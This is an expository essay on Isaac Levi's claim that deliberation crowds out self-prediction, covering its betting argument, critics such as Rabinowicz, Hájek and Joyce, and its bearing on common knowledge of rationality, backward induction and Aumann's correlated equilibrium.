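# Isaac Levi on deliberation, prediction and correlated equilibrium in game theory

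## A bet on one's own act: why Levi held that deliberation excludes self-prediction

Isaac Levi (1930–2018) was an American philosopher who wrote on belief, probability and rational choice. He taught at Columbia University from 1970. In *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Seidenfeld places him in the tradition of American pragmatism and says he used decision theory on nearly every problem. One of Levi's best-known claims, the crowding-out thesis, is that deliberation crowds out prediction: a person deciding between two acts cannot at the same time use a probability that she will pick the first.

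The thesis bears on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Game theorists often assume that each player has beliefs about everyone's actions, including her own. The economist Robert Aumann relied on such beliefs when he argued that rational players reach what he called a correlated equilibrium. Levi thought that no player could hold such beliefs about her own action while deliberating. He argued for this in chapters 2 (*Rationality, prediction, and autonomous choice*) and 4 (*Consequentialism and sequential choice*) of his essay collection *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), and applied it to game theory in chapter 5 (*Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*). His fullest statement is *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), which answers doubts that Wlodek Rabinowicz raised in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*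 (2002).

The thesis reflects a view about what principles of rationality are for. An observer who assumes that people mostly act rationally can use the principles to predict them, while a person making a decision uses them to check her own choices. Levi argued in chapter 2 that principles meant for self-criticism cannot also serve as laws of prediction, and with the betting argument he tries to show why.

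### Probabilities, bets and options

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability if the agent does the act. An act that yields a utility of 20 with probability 0.3, and otherwise 0, has an expected utility of 6. The usual principle of rational choice is to take an option with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, which Levi called credal probabilities. He thought their purpose was to be used in calculating expected utility.

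Bets can be used to measure credal probabilities. Suppose, using Rabinowicz's prices, that someone would pay at most 90 for a ticket that pays 200 if it rains tomorrow. Her betting rate for rain is the price divided by the prize, 90/200 or 0.45. If she maximises expected utility and her utility is linear in money, 0.45 is also her credal probability for rain. At that probability, her expected gain from a net win of 110 equals her expected loss from losing 90 (0.45 × 110 = 0.55 × 90), so she is indifferent between buying and selling the ticket at 90.

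An agent's available options are the ones she can choose. Her admissible options are the available ones that the principles of rational choice permit. If she can choose a payoff of 10 or 6, both options are available but only the 10 is admissible. A serious possibility is anything she is not certain is false.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

In Levi's 2007 wording, the weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options should judge each to be a serious possibility. She cannot be certain that she will do *a*, because then she would be certain that she will not do *b*.

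The strong thesis goes further by ruling out any credal probability for her taking a particular option. If her options are *a*, *b* and *c*, she should have no probability for "*a* or *b*" either, only the trivial certainty that she will do one of the three. The thesis also rules out vague probabilities. Levi's general theory uses a set of probabilities to represent an unsettled state of mind, but he required that set to be empty for an agent's present options.

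Rabinowicz had formulated the weak thesis differently, as a ban on giving any option a probability of zero or one. Levi found this too strong, because probability one need not be certainty. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads converges to a half with probability one, yet nobody has to regard its failing to converge as impossible. Similarly, an option could have probability zero and still be a serious possibility. This can happen when someone chooses among infinitely many equally likely options, but the distinction hardly matters in a choice between two acts.

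Both theses concern only the choice the agent is making now. Other people may predict what she will do, and she may predict her own later choices. Levi said that in a plan with several stages, she can have probabilities at stage one for what she will do at stage two, since she is not yet choosing that. She may also have conditional probabilities, such as how likely some result is if she does *a*.

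The ban does spread, however, to events that are correlated with her act. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, a long attack on the thesis, imagines a man who is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. Any probability he gives to her worrying is then his probability for Iraq. A looser link has the same effect. For an act *A* and an event *E*, the probability calculus yields

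P(*A*) = [P(*E*) − P(*E* | not-*A*)] / [P(*E* | *A*) − P(*E* | not-*A*)].

Suppose his wife will worry with probability 0.9 if he goes to Iraq and 0.1 if he goes to Italy. If he assigns probability 0.3 to her worrying, he is committed to a probability of (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25 for going to Iraq. Levi accepted this consequence, so he had to say that the man should assign no probability to his wife's worrying until he has made up his mind, which is hard to accept when the decision is about a holiday.

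### The bet

Suppose an agent can do *a*, which is worth 10 units of utility to her, or *b*, which is worth 6. Someone offers her a bet that pays *S* if she does *a*, at a price *P*, with both amounts also in units of utility. She can take or refuse the bet whichever act she chooses, so she now has four options instead of two. With a stake of *S* = 5, their values are as follows.

| Option | Value | *P* = 4 | *P* = 5 | *P* = 6 |
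|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, taking the bet | 10 + *S* − *P* | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| *a*, refusing it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *b*, taking the bet | 6 − *P* | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *b*, refusing it | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At any price below 5, she does best by doing *a* and taking the bet. At exactly 5, this is only as good as doing *a* alone, and above 5 she should decline the bet. So the most she should pay is the whole stake, and her betting rate for *a* is 5/5 = 1. The rate is the same for other stakes and for other values of the two acts, as long as *a* is the better one.

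If her betting rate is her credal probability, she is certain that she will do *a*, and *b* is no longer a serious possibility. By the weak thesis, *b* is then not one of her options. Only *a* is available, and it is also the only admissible option. The same reasoning applies whenever an agent has probabilities for her own acts. Her only available options are the admissible ones, so the principles of choice have nothing left to rule out. For example, if *a* and *b* are equally good and a third act *c* is worse, she should pay the full stake for a bet that she will do "*a* or *b*", and *c* is no longer available.

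Levi did not think this contradictory, since a person can consistently regard herself as having only one option. But principles of choice that never rule anything out are useless to someone who wants to check her own conduct by them. Levi avoided the result by denying that she has a probability for *a*.

Levi moves too quickly from a betting rate of 1 to absolute certainty. His reason is that the fair price is exactly *S*, without even an infinitesimal deduction. But someone betting on the endless coin tosses should also pay exactly *S*, and Levi himself held that she need not be certain in that case. This matters little when there are only two acts, and his critics have mostly objected to other steps.

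### Must the bet stand on its own?

Rabinowicz objected that the four options show only that the agent would accept a package, *a* plus the bet, whereas a betting rate should measure what she would pay for the bet itself. He compared her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is ready to swerve into the next lane and accelerate. If the motorist has some doubt whether he will swerve, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, a bet that costs 5 and pays 5 is a bad buy for someone who might still do *b*, because she can lose 5 and cannot gain anything.

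Levi replied that the example leaves no room for such doubts. The agent chooses the package as a whole, and to count it as an option she must already believe that she will carry it out if she chooses it. To consider the bet on its own, we have to change the situation so that she decides only whether to take the bet and has no control over whether *a* or *b* comes about. If she then gives *a* a probability of 0.7, she should pay up to 3.5 for the stake of 5, and her preference for *a* is irrelevant unless she is prone to wishful thinking. Levi accepted that she can have a probability for *a* in that situation, which is no counterexample to his thesis because she is not deliberating between *a* and *b*.

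I think this is a good answer to the motorist but a poor defence of the number 1, and a second objection from Rabinowicz shows why.

Suppose the two acts are equally good, worth 10 each, and the agent is offered a bet on *a* that costs 4.99 and pays a stake of 5. Doing *a* with the bet is worth 10.01, more than any other option. The same holds for *b* if she is offered a bet on *b* instead. Both acts then have a betting rate of 1, which is incoherent, since she cannot do both. Levi agreed that this result would be absurd. He answered that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both bets, and that a tie fixes the betting rate only for "*a* or *b*", not for each act. But Rabinowicz had let the agent take only one of the bets, never both, and when only the bet on *a* is offered, the same calculation still gives a rate of 1.

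The same trouble arises when the acts are not tied. In the earlier example, *a* is worth 10 and *b* is worth 6. If a bet on *b* costs 10 and pays 15, doing *b* with the bet is worth 6 + 5 = 11, and she should take it. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, doing *b* with it is worth only 8, and she should refuse. The ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both cases. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had made the general point in 1977 that whether someone should bet on her own act depends on her net gain and not on the odds. These bets therefore measure how much it takes to change her mind, and *b* has no betting rate, although a probability of one for *a* would require a rate of zero for *b*.

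Levi could accept that. In 2007 he doubted that an agent has a betting rate while deliberating, and held that if there is one, it does not reveal a degree of belief. He also said that his argument had always depended on equating betting rates with degrees of belief, and admitted that he had not made this explicit in 1997.

Levi's critics deny that probabilities are always betting rates. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning and his confidence would collapse. The bet would change the confidence it is supposed to measure, but nobody concludes that he has no degree of belief about falling asleep. The philosopher James Joyce makes the same complaint about Levi's model of measuring belief. If ordinary wagers cannot elicit the probabilities of acts, he argues, those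 probabilities are "difficult to measure", but that does not make them incoherent. Liu and Price quote his 2002 reply to Levi at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent would have no probabilities for her options if every probability were a betting rate, but he concludes that some probabilities are not betting rates.

Rabinowicz designed a bet that would give the agent no new motive to do *a* or to avoid it. She commits to either buying or selling a bet on *a* at a set price, whichever the other party later demands, and she has no idea which it will be. If her probability for *a* is 0.7 and the stake is 5, buying at price *P* has an expected value of 3.5 − *P* and selling has *P* − 3.5. An agent who guards against the worse of the two will accept only a price of 3.5, and dividing that by the stake gives her probability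 of 0.7. He concedes that complete ignorance of what the other party will demand is rare, and that under Levi's rule for choice under uncertainty she would turn the commitment down. The construction also assumes that she has a probability for *a*, though it does show that such a probability could have some connection to betting.

### Certain of *b*'s absence, and still able to do it

In the other half of his argument, Levi claims that if an agent is certain she will choose rationally, principles of choice exclude none of her options. Hájek replies that a rational agent need not be certain of this, since her evidence about herself is rarely that good. Even if she is certain, she may not yet know which option is rational, and she can deliberate to find out. An ideal agent who sees the answer at once has no need to deliberate.

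These replies are weaker than they seem, because Levi derives the agent's certainty from the bet rather than simply assuming that she trusts her own rationality. Someone who equates probabilities with betting rates therefore cannot block the argument just by saying that the agent might doubt her own rationality.

Hájek's remaining reply, that he can still order the white wine when he is certain he will order the red, is a stronger objection. Levi counts an option as available only if the agent's full beliefs leave it open. Rabinowicz calls this condition controversial but grants it for the sake of argument. Without this condition, an agent who is certain that she will do *a* can still have *b* among her options, and a principle of choice can still rule out *b*. Levi's argument therefore depends on the weak thesis as much as on the bet.

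The weak thesis has some merit, since someone who has settled that she will not do *b* has stopped deliberating about it. But she may have settled it by comparing 10 with 6. In that case the principle of choice had already excluded *b*, and it is hard to see the harm in its having nothing left to exclude.

### Act probabilities with no work to do

By 2007 Levi was claiming less than his critics thought. He wrote that an agent could coherently assign credal probabilities to her own options while deliberating, and called such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon". In his view, probabilities are for determining the expected values of options, and an agent cannot use these ones that way. The strong thesis had become a rule that she should do without them.

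Levi credited Spohn with this line of thought. Spohn argued that to decide between *a* and *b*, a person needs to know what each act could lead to, how likely each result is, and how much she would like it. She doesn't need the probability that she will do *a*. An act worth 10 to her is still better than one worth 6, whether that probability is 0.2 or 0.9. Since the probability doesn't affect her choices or preferences, nobody could infer it from them, and Spohn saw no point in including it in a model of her decision.

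As a reason to leave the number out of the calculation, this is convincing for a case like the one above. It is much weaker as a reason to think that she has no such number. Rabinowicz points out that being useless is not the same as being harmful. Suppose that on Monday she has good evidence about what she will choose on Tuesday, and forms a probability from it. On Tuesday she starts to deliberate and remembers the evidence perfectly well. Why should the probability go? A defender of Levi might say that it survives in the part of the mind that assesses facts, walled off from the part that chooses. Rabinowicz suggests this reading himself, and then asks what the wall is for if the probability does no damage. (He also thought that it could do some good.)

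Hájek adds that degrees of belief mainly serve to record uncertainty, whether or not anyone uses them in a decision. Someone is torn between offers from two universities when one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000. She is still deliberating, but surely she is now more likely to take that job, and she can see this as well as anyone.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Although Joyce criticizes Levi, he agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always a fallacy, and that the probability of an act should not figure in the expected utility of any act. He uses act probabilities instead to explain how a decision comes about. On his account, an agent's confidence that she will decide on *a* grows as *a* comes to look better to her, and when she reaches certainty she has decided. Because this belief makes itself true, she need not fit it to the evidence of her past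 conduct, as she would have to fit a belief about somebody else to the evidence of theirs.

Liu and Price argue that this leaves little to disagree about. They begin with Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. In Ramsey's model the crowding-out thesis holds, because a gamble on an agent's own present choice only adds a prize to one of her options. It is easy to build a model in which the thesis fails, by giving the agent a digital assistant that predicts her choices from her purchases and restaurant bookings and counting the assistant's probabilities as hers. Joyce describes a growing belief about one's decision, which Ramsey would have called forming an intention. Both camps hold that a deliberating agent finds out what she will do by deciding, not by studying the evidence about herself.

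This fits Levi's 2007 position quite well, since he and Joyce both keep act probabilities out of the calculation of expected utility, but it leaves the problem of events correlated with an act. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put money in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would also take a second box. Under causal decision theory, which Joyce defends, the agent weighs her acts by what they would bring about, and for that she needs a probability that the closed box is full. Suppose she sets it at 0.6, and the predictor is right 99 times in 100 whichever act she predicts. The agent is then committed to a probability of 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598 that she will take one box. Levi concluded that this is not a proper decision problem. Hájek takes the same connection as a reason to let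 agents have probabilities for their own acts. They disagree here about which probabilities a person may use when she decides, so clearer terms would not settle the dispute.

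## A game with a dominated move: must players believe that everyone is rational?

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the simplest games, each player acts once, without seeing what the others do. In the game below, Row chooses between Up and Down, and Column chooses between Left and Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second, in units of utility, and both players know the whole table.

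| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Column gets 2 from Left and 1 from Right, whatever Row does. One action dominates another if it is better whatever the other players do, so Left dominates Right. Row's choice is harder because Up is better against Left and Down is better against Right. If *p* is her probability that Column plays Left, Up has an expected utility of 3*p* and Down has one of *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*. Up is better if *p* is above one half.

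A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player would gain by changing only her own. The only one in this game is Up and Left, because Column would always gain by switching from Right to Left, and Row would gain by switching from Down to Up when Column plays Left. The textbook advice to Row is therefore to play Up, but that is good advice only if Row has reason to expect Column to play Left.

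### Kadane and Larkey: an empirical question

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Kadane and Larkey asked what happens to game theory if probabilities are a player's own degrees of belief. In *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*, Levi starts from their answer. As he summarises it, a player should maximise expected utility given her probabilities for the other players' moves, but no norm of rationality specifies how she should arrive at those probabilities. Whether the others are rational, whether they think she is, and what they want are all empirical questions. She should use whatever evidence she has about how they behave.

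Suppose Row has watched Column play similar games and seen her choose the dominated action seven times in ten, perhaps because she misreads tables. Row sets *p* at 0.3. Up is then worth 0.9 and Down is worth 1.7, so Row should play Down. If Column happens to play Left this time, Row gets 1 when she could have had 3, and the result is not a Nash equilibrium. Yet both players chose the best action given their own beliefs, and Row had good evidence for hers. Kadane, Seidenfeld and Bicchieri (2011), in *Equilibrium, common knowledge, and optimal sequential decisions*, recall that DeGroot and Kadane reached the same conclusion in 1983 about players who move in turn.

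On this approach, Kadane and Larkey thought, some traditional distinctions between games matter little, such as whether there are two players or many, or whether one player's gain is the other's loss. It matters more whether the players meet repeatedly, which makes sense if Row's task is to learn what Column is like. In a second paper, *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), Kadane and Larkey complained that researchers often confuse claims about how people should decide with claims about how they do. The claim that Column ought to play Left is a norm for Column, but Row needs to predict what Column will do. Levi draws much the same distinction between self-criticism and prediction.

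The economist John Harsanyi defended the traditional approach in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He wrote that a solution concept such as Nash equilibrium is meant to describe rational action among people who expect each other to act rationally, and that rejecting it discards the information that they are rational and expect this of each other. He added that even players who expect others to be less than fully rational can use the theory as a guide to what those others will do.

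If Row has this information, she should use it, and *p* becomes 1. But Kadane and Larkey denied that Row has to take Column to be rational, not that one can study how to play against opponents one takes to be rational. Harsanyi's reply gives Row no reason to ignore a record of seven mistakes in ten.

In many games, the information also isn't enough to imply a Nash equilibrium. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, cite a result that Bernheim and Pearce proved in 1984. If the players' rationality is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), they will choose actions that survive repeated deletion of dominated ones. In the game above, we first delete Right. Up then dominates Down, so we delete Down too, leaving Up and Left. But if no action is dominated, the procedure deletes nothing.

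Assuming common knowledge of rationality can also lead to strange advice. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, discusses two generals on separate hilltops who will win if they attack together and meet disaster if only one attacks. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. In simple models they attack only if they commonly believe that they will, and no number of messages can produce that belief. In these models they should therefore stay put even after seventeen messages, which is absurd, and in experiments with similar choices many people act after a few. Lederman showed that this result depends on common belief in the generals' rationality. If that belief stops at any finite level, rational generals can attack. He concludes that common knowledge of rationality is a technical assumption that makes models easier to handle, and that a person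 can be rational without knowing that others are. This supports Kadane and Larkey, though it gives no reason to think that a player could not have such knowledge.

### Levi's objection: what Row knows about herself

Levi's own objection is about what Row believes about herself. If everyone knows that everyone is rational, then Row knows that she is rational. We can apply the argument to this game in four steps, following Rabinowicz's reconstruction of it from chapter 5.

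1. Row knows that Column is rational, so she is certain that Column will play Left.
2. She works out that Up, which is now worth 3, is the rational choice and that Down, worth 1, is not.
3. She knows that she herself is rational and will act accordingly, so she is certain that she will not play Down.
4. By the weak thesis, an act that she is certain not to do is not an option for her, so she has only Up.

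Column reaches this conclusion in fewer steps, since she can rule out Right without thinking about Row. Each player began with two actions and now has only one, so neither has anything to decide. Game theorists normally assume that the players also know the table, including that Row can choose Down. On Levi's view of what an option is, players who can do the arithmetic cannot know both that Row can choose Down and that everyone is rational.

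The argument doesn't involve bets, so the objections to equating probabilities with betting rates don't affect it. But it depends on the weak thesis, so one could again reply that the principle of choice had served its purpose once Row had compared 3 with 1.

Arnis Vilks, an economist in Leipzig, formalized this answer. He first showed how hard the problem is to avoid in standard epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, in which agents immediately believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose an agent can do only one of two acts, prefers the first, and knows this and that she is rational. In this logic, she regards an act as possible if she does not believe that she won't do it. If she regards both acts as possible, she knows that she does. She can then infer that she will do the one she prefers, so she believes that she won't do the other. This contradicts the assumption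 that she regards both as possible.

*A Logic for Changing Beliefs with Applications to Reasoning about Choice* (Vilks 1999) avoids the contradiction by giving the agent different beliefs at successive moments. At first Row regards both Up and Down as possible. A moment later she has drawn the conclusion, knows that she will not play Down, and remembers that she previously thought she might. This is a fair description of how people make up their minds. Levi would probably have resisted this approach, because he usually wrote about what an agent's beliefs commit her to, and Row's beliefs commit her to the conclusion from the start. But people often deliberate because they have not yet seen what follows from their beliefs. It seems too strict to say that Row has already lost an option because of a conclusion she hasn't drawn.

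### Mutual belief in place of common knowledge

Another answer is to accept the weak thesis and assume less about the players. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed this in 2000, and Rabinowicz developed it. They first replace knowledge with belief, since players act on what they believe whether or not it is true. But common belief in rationality still includes Row's belief that she is rational, so they drop that belief too. Under mutual belief in rationality, each player believes that everyone *else* is rational, everyone believes that this is so, and so on.

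Rabinowicz defines the idea level by level. At level one, Row believes that Column is rational and Column believes that Row is. At level two, each believes that level one holds, so Row believes that Column believes that Row is rational, and so on without end. Row does not have to believe at any level that she is rational herself. Schick's own version, reciprocal belief, is slightly weaker because it leaves out what players believe about their own beliefs. For example, Row need not believe that she believes Column to be rational. The two versions are equivalent if people always believe that they have the beliefs they have.

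The repair works in the game above. Row believes that Column is rational, so she sets *p* at 1, compares 3 with 1 and plays Up. Level one is enough for this. Row has to be rational to reason this way and act on the result, but her deliberation does not need her own rationality as a premise. A theorist predicting her move does need that premise.

Row's beliefs about Column can still lead her to predict her own choice. Row believes that Column believes that Row is rational. If she also thinks that Column is right about this, she must believe that she is rational, and then she is certain that she will not play Down. Rabinowicz points out that mutual *knowledge* of rationality would have this effect automatically, because people can only know what is true. If Row knows that Column knows that Row is rational, then Row also knows that she is rational. With only mutual belief, she can leave open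 whether Column is right.

That is consistent, but it puts Row in an awkward position. By level three she believes that Column takes her to be rational and to expect Left, so she can work out that Column must be certain she will play Up. Suppose that Column has been right nine times in ten when certain about Row's moves. Row would naturally assign probability 0.9 to Column's being right this time. But Column is right if and only if Row plays Up, so Row now assigns probability 0.9 to her own playing Up. This is compatible with the weak thesis, since Down remains a serious possibility, but not with the strong thesis. On Levi's full view, Row may be certain of what Column expects but may not assign a probability to Column's being right.

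In this game Row could avoid the difficulty by having no opinion about what Column expects, since Left is best for Column whatever Row does. She could not do so if Column's best action depended on hers. The repair therefore answers the objection from the weak thesis, as intended, but someone who also accepts the strong thesis has to restrict Row's beliefs further. In his 2007 reply, Levi allowed that game theory might not need common knowledge of rationality. He said it was important to find out whether it does, and that his thesis made the question more urgent.

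### Games with several moves

A player who will move again later may need to predict what she will do then. Rabinowicz gives an example with two players, X and Y. X moves first and can either end the game, which gives each player 9, or continue. If she continues, Y can either end the game, which gives each player 0, or pass the move back to X. X then chooses between 10 for each player and 0 for each player.

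The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move. At that move, X would choose 10 over 0. Y expects this and passes the move back, and X expects all of this, so she continues at the start. Her first move thus depends on a prediction about her last one. Suppose she is sure that Y will pass the move back, and she assigns probability *r* to then taking the 10. Continuing is worth 10*r*, which is more than 9 only if *r* is above 0.9.

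Levi had no objection to this prediction, since X is not yet making her last choice. Schick was stricter and applied the weak thesis even to choices that an agent expects to face later, arguing that she can already agonise over them. Rabinowicz replied that this would make backward induction impossible in some cases, and gave this game as an example. But X does not need to be certain about her last move. A probability of 0.95 would be enough, and even Schick's extended thesis allows that. She would be stuck only if the strong thesis applied to later choices too, because she would then have no probability to compare with 0.9. Spohn seems to have considered such an extension in 1978, but by 1999 he allowed agents to have probabilities for their future acts.

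Present and later choices are hard to keep apart in this way. X's best reason to expect that she will take the 10 is that she is rational, and it would be odd for her to use this to predict her last move while having no view about her first. Rabinowicz mentions a type of case in which the two cannot be separated at all. An absent-minded agent faces the same choice more than once and cannot tell whether she has faced it before. To evaluate her options, she may need to estimate what she does on the other occasions. Since she knows that the same factors determine her choice each time, the estimate also applies to the choice she is making now.

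Levi also used the difference between present and later choices against the economist Peter Hammond. A plan specifies what an agent will do at every point where she may have to choose. Theorists often treat a problem with several moves (the extensive form) as equivalent to a single choice among plans at the start (the normal form). Hammond based a theory of rational choice on a principle of this kind. According to his *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, an agent's behaviour should lead to the same consequences in any two decision trees that make the same consequences available. He proves that if she meets this requirement and is dynamically consistent in every finite tree, she has a complete ranking of the consequences. With chance events and some further conditions, he derives the maximisation of expected utility.

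Levi answers that X cannot choose the plan "continue, then take the 10" at the start. An option must be something she is sure will happen if she chooses it, and her first move doesn't settle her last. For now, she can only choose to continue or stop. This can change what she should do. If *r* is 0.8, continuing is worth only 8 and she should stop, but the plan would be worth 10 if she could choose it.

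If X were certain that she would be rational later and would still prefer 10 to 0, the two methods would give the same result. But they can give different results even for a rational agent if she cannot rank everything she might choose. Levi thought this was common when values conflict. Consider someone who cannot rank a career in music against a career in law, even if one of them came with an extra $1,000. At stage one she can accept a job in law with a $1,000 bonus, or she can wait. If she waits, she will choose at stage two between music and law without the bonus. In a single choice among the three outcomes, she would reject law without the bonus because law with the bonus is better. But once she has waited, the bonus is gone, and she can reasonably choose either career.

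Choosing step by step can thus lead her to an outcome she would have ruled out when choosing a plan. Hammond's principle forbids this, so it requires her to have a complete ranking. Because Levi rejected the equivalence between the two kinds of choice, he could allow rational people to have incomplete rankings.

He presented this as a consequence of the crowding-out thesis, but it doesn't depend on that thesis. Someone who assigns probabilities to her present acts can still distinguish between what she can settle now and what she can only predict. Hammond's extension of his theory to games is also closer to Levi's view than one might expect. To work out a player's probabilities, he imagines a copy of her who can bet on what the *other* players will do without affecting anyone else's payoffs. In the game between Row and Column, Row's copy would bet on whether Column plays Left, and the method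 doesn't give Row a probability for playing Up herself.

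## Chicken and Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Neither driver has a dominated action, so neither can work out what a rational opponent will do by ruling one out. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) uses the payoffs below, where Top and Left mean swerving.

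| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Row does better with Bottom against Left and with Top against Right, so neither dominates. The game has two Nash equilibria in which one player swerves and the other does not. In a third, each player swerves with probability 2/3. If Column does this, Top and Bottom both give Row an expected payoff of 4⅔, so she has no reason to prefer either.

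The players can do better with the help of a mediator. Suppose the mediator has three cards, marked "Top, Left", "Top, Right" and "Bottom, Left". She draws one at random and privately tells each player only that player's half of it. Assume that Column obeys. If Row hears Top, Column is equally likely to have heard Left or Right, so Top is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 to Row and Bottom is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. If Row hears Bottom, Column must have heard Left, so Bottom is worth 7 and Top is worth 6. Row does best to obey either way, and by symmetry so does Column. Each player's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, and no lottery over the three Nash equilibria would give both of them that much.

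The cards produce a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player gains by departing from the action it assigns her, given that the others follow theirs. If *p*(*j*, *k*) is the probability of the combination (*j*, *k*) and *u*(*j*, *k*) is Row's payoff from it, the condition for Row is that

Σₖ *p*(*j*, *k*) [*u*(*j*, *k*) − *u*(*q*, *k*)] ≥ 0

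for every action *j* and every alternative *q*. A similar condition applies to Column. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann thought the usual argument for Nash equilibrium was circular, because Row should play her part only if she expects Column to play his, and Column should play his only if he expects Row to play hers. He argued that correlated equilibrium follows from the Bayesian view that people can assign probabilities to everything, including the players' actions. His theorem doesn't need a mediator, because whatever information the players have can take the place of the cards.

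The model contains a set of possible states of the world, and three are enough for Chicken. Each state specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what everyone does.

| State | Row plays | Column plays | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Top | Left | 1/3 |
| β | Top | Right | 1/3 |
| γ | Bottom | Left | 1/3 |

Row cannot tell α from β, and Column cannot tell α from γ. Aumann assumes that the players have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probability distribution and their beliefs differ only because their information differs. He also assumes that at every state each player knows her own action and is Bayes rational, meaning that her action maximizes her expected utility given her information. Since no one is irrational at any state in the model, this amounts to common knowledge of rationality. Aumann proved that, under these assumptions,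 the prior distribution over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium.

The proof starts from a larger model, in which several pieces of information might lead Row to play Top. Top is at least as good for her as Bottom given each of them, so it is also at least as good on average, weighting each by its prior probability. This average is her expected payoff given only that she plays Top, so the condition for a correlated equilibrium holds for Top. The same reasoning works for Bottom and for Column's actions, and because the players share a prior, a single distribution meets all the conditions. Aumann also proved the converse, that every correlated equilibrium can arise in this way.

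He saw this as a reply to Kadane and Larkey, who in his view had ignored how a rational player must consider the other players' reasoning about her.

### Row's probability for her own action

Levi held that if deliberation crowds out prediction, there can be neither a common prior nor common knowledge of rationality of the kind Aumann needs. Rabinowicz explains that the prior is a problem because it gives each player probabilities for her own actions. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that contain it. In Chicken, Row therefore assigns a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 to playing Top herself, which the strong thesis forbids while she is deliberating.

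The model also conflicts with the weak thesis. At α, Row knows that she plays Top, so on Levi's view Bottom is not an option for her. Yet she counts as Bayes rational because Top is at least as good as Bottom.

Aumann anticipated a similar complaint. He admitted that a state seems to force each player's decision on her, but replied that the model describes the point of view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose. The players can still choose whatever they want. Row has to consider this point of view too, because Column doesn't know what Row knows. At α, Column thinks the state might be γ. Row must therefore take γ into account to work out what Column will do, even though she knows γ is not the actual state.

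Aumann argued that Row conditions her expectations about Column on the information that leads her to her choice, not on the choice itself. He was addressing why it may seem odd for her own choice to affect what she expects Column to do.

This is a good reply to the objection from the weak thesis. As in Vilks's logic, Row can compare 4 with 3.5 before she knows that she will play Top, and the proof depends on this comparison. The reply works less well against the strong thesis, because if Row adopts the observer's point of view, she also adopts the probability of 2/3. To avoid this, she would have to use the observer's prior only to work out what Column believes. Row can know that Column gives Top a probability of one half without assigning it a probability herself.

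Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*, argues further that players with a common prior cannot choose independently at all. On his view, if both players regard as possible a state in which Row plays Top and Column plays Left, Row cannot switch to Bottom while Column stays with Left. But this confuses what Row would not do with what she could not do. The state specifies that she plays Top, and Aumann's comparison requires only that Column would still have played Left if she had played Bottom. Levi's objection is better because it concerns what Row can believe while she is choosing.

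### Whose prior is it?

How strong Levi's objection is depends on who holds the prior and what it is about. Levi doesn't distinguish these possibilities in his 2007 paper, so the verdicts that follow are not his.

If only an outside observer holds the prior, no player needs a probability for her own act, and Levi's objection does not apply. But the players act on their own beliefs, so the observer's distribution is a correlated equilibrium only if it fits what Row and Column believe about each other. Their rationality does not guarantee that any single distribution fits both players' beliefs.

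Rabinowicz generally thought that game theory could survive the strong thesis, but here he admitted that he did not know whether the common prior could be relaxed without losing the results that depend on it. *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty* (Guarino and Tsakas 2021) describes a framework in which it can be. Players have beliefs about each other's strategies and beliefs, but none about their own strategies. The analyst adds a common prior, a distribution that must yield each player's beliefs when conditioned on her type, which encodes all her beliefs.

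This is not yet enough for a correlated equilibrium. In one of their examples, Ann chooses U or D and Bob chooses L or R. Both get 1 if they play U and L, or D and R, and 0 otherwise. Each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. These beliefs fit a distribution in which Ann and Bob always coordinate, but also one in which they never do. The second is not a correlated equilibrium, since Ann would gain by switching.

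Eddie Dekel and Marciano Siniscalchi had dealt with such cases in 2015 by adding a condition called Action Independence. Given Ann's type, the analyst's distribution must imply the same beliefs about Bob whichever strategy she chooses. In the example, only the distribution that gives each combination a probability of 1/4 satisfies this. They proved that if players have a common prior that meets the condition, are rational and commonly believe in rationality, they reach a correlated equilibrium.

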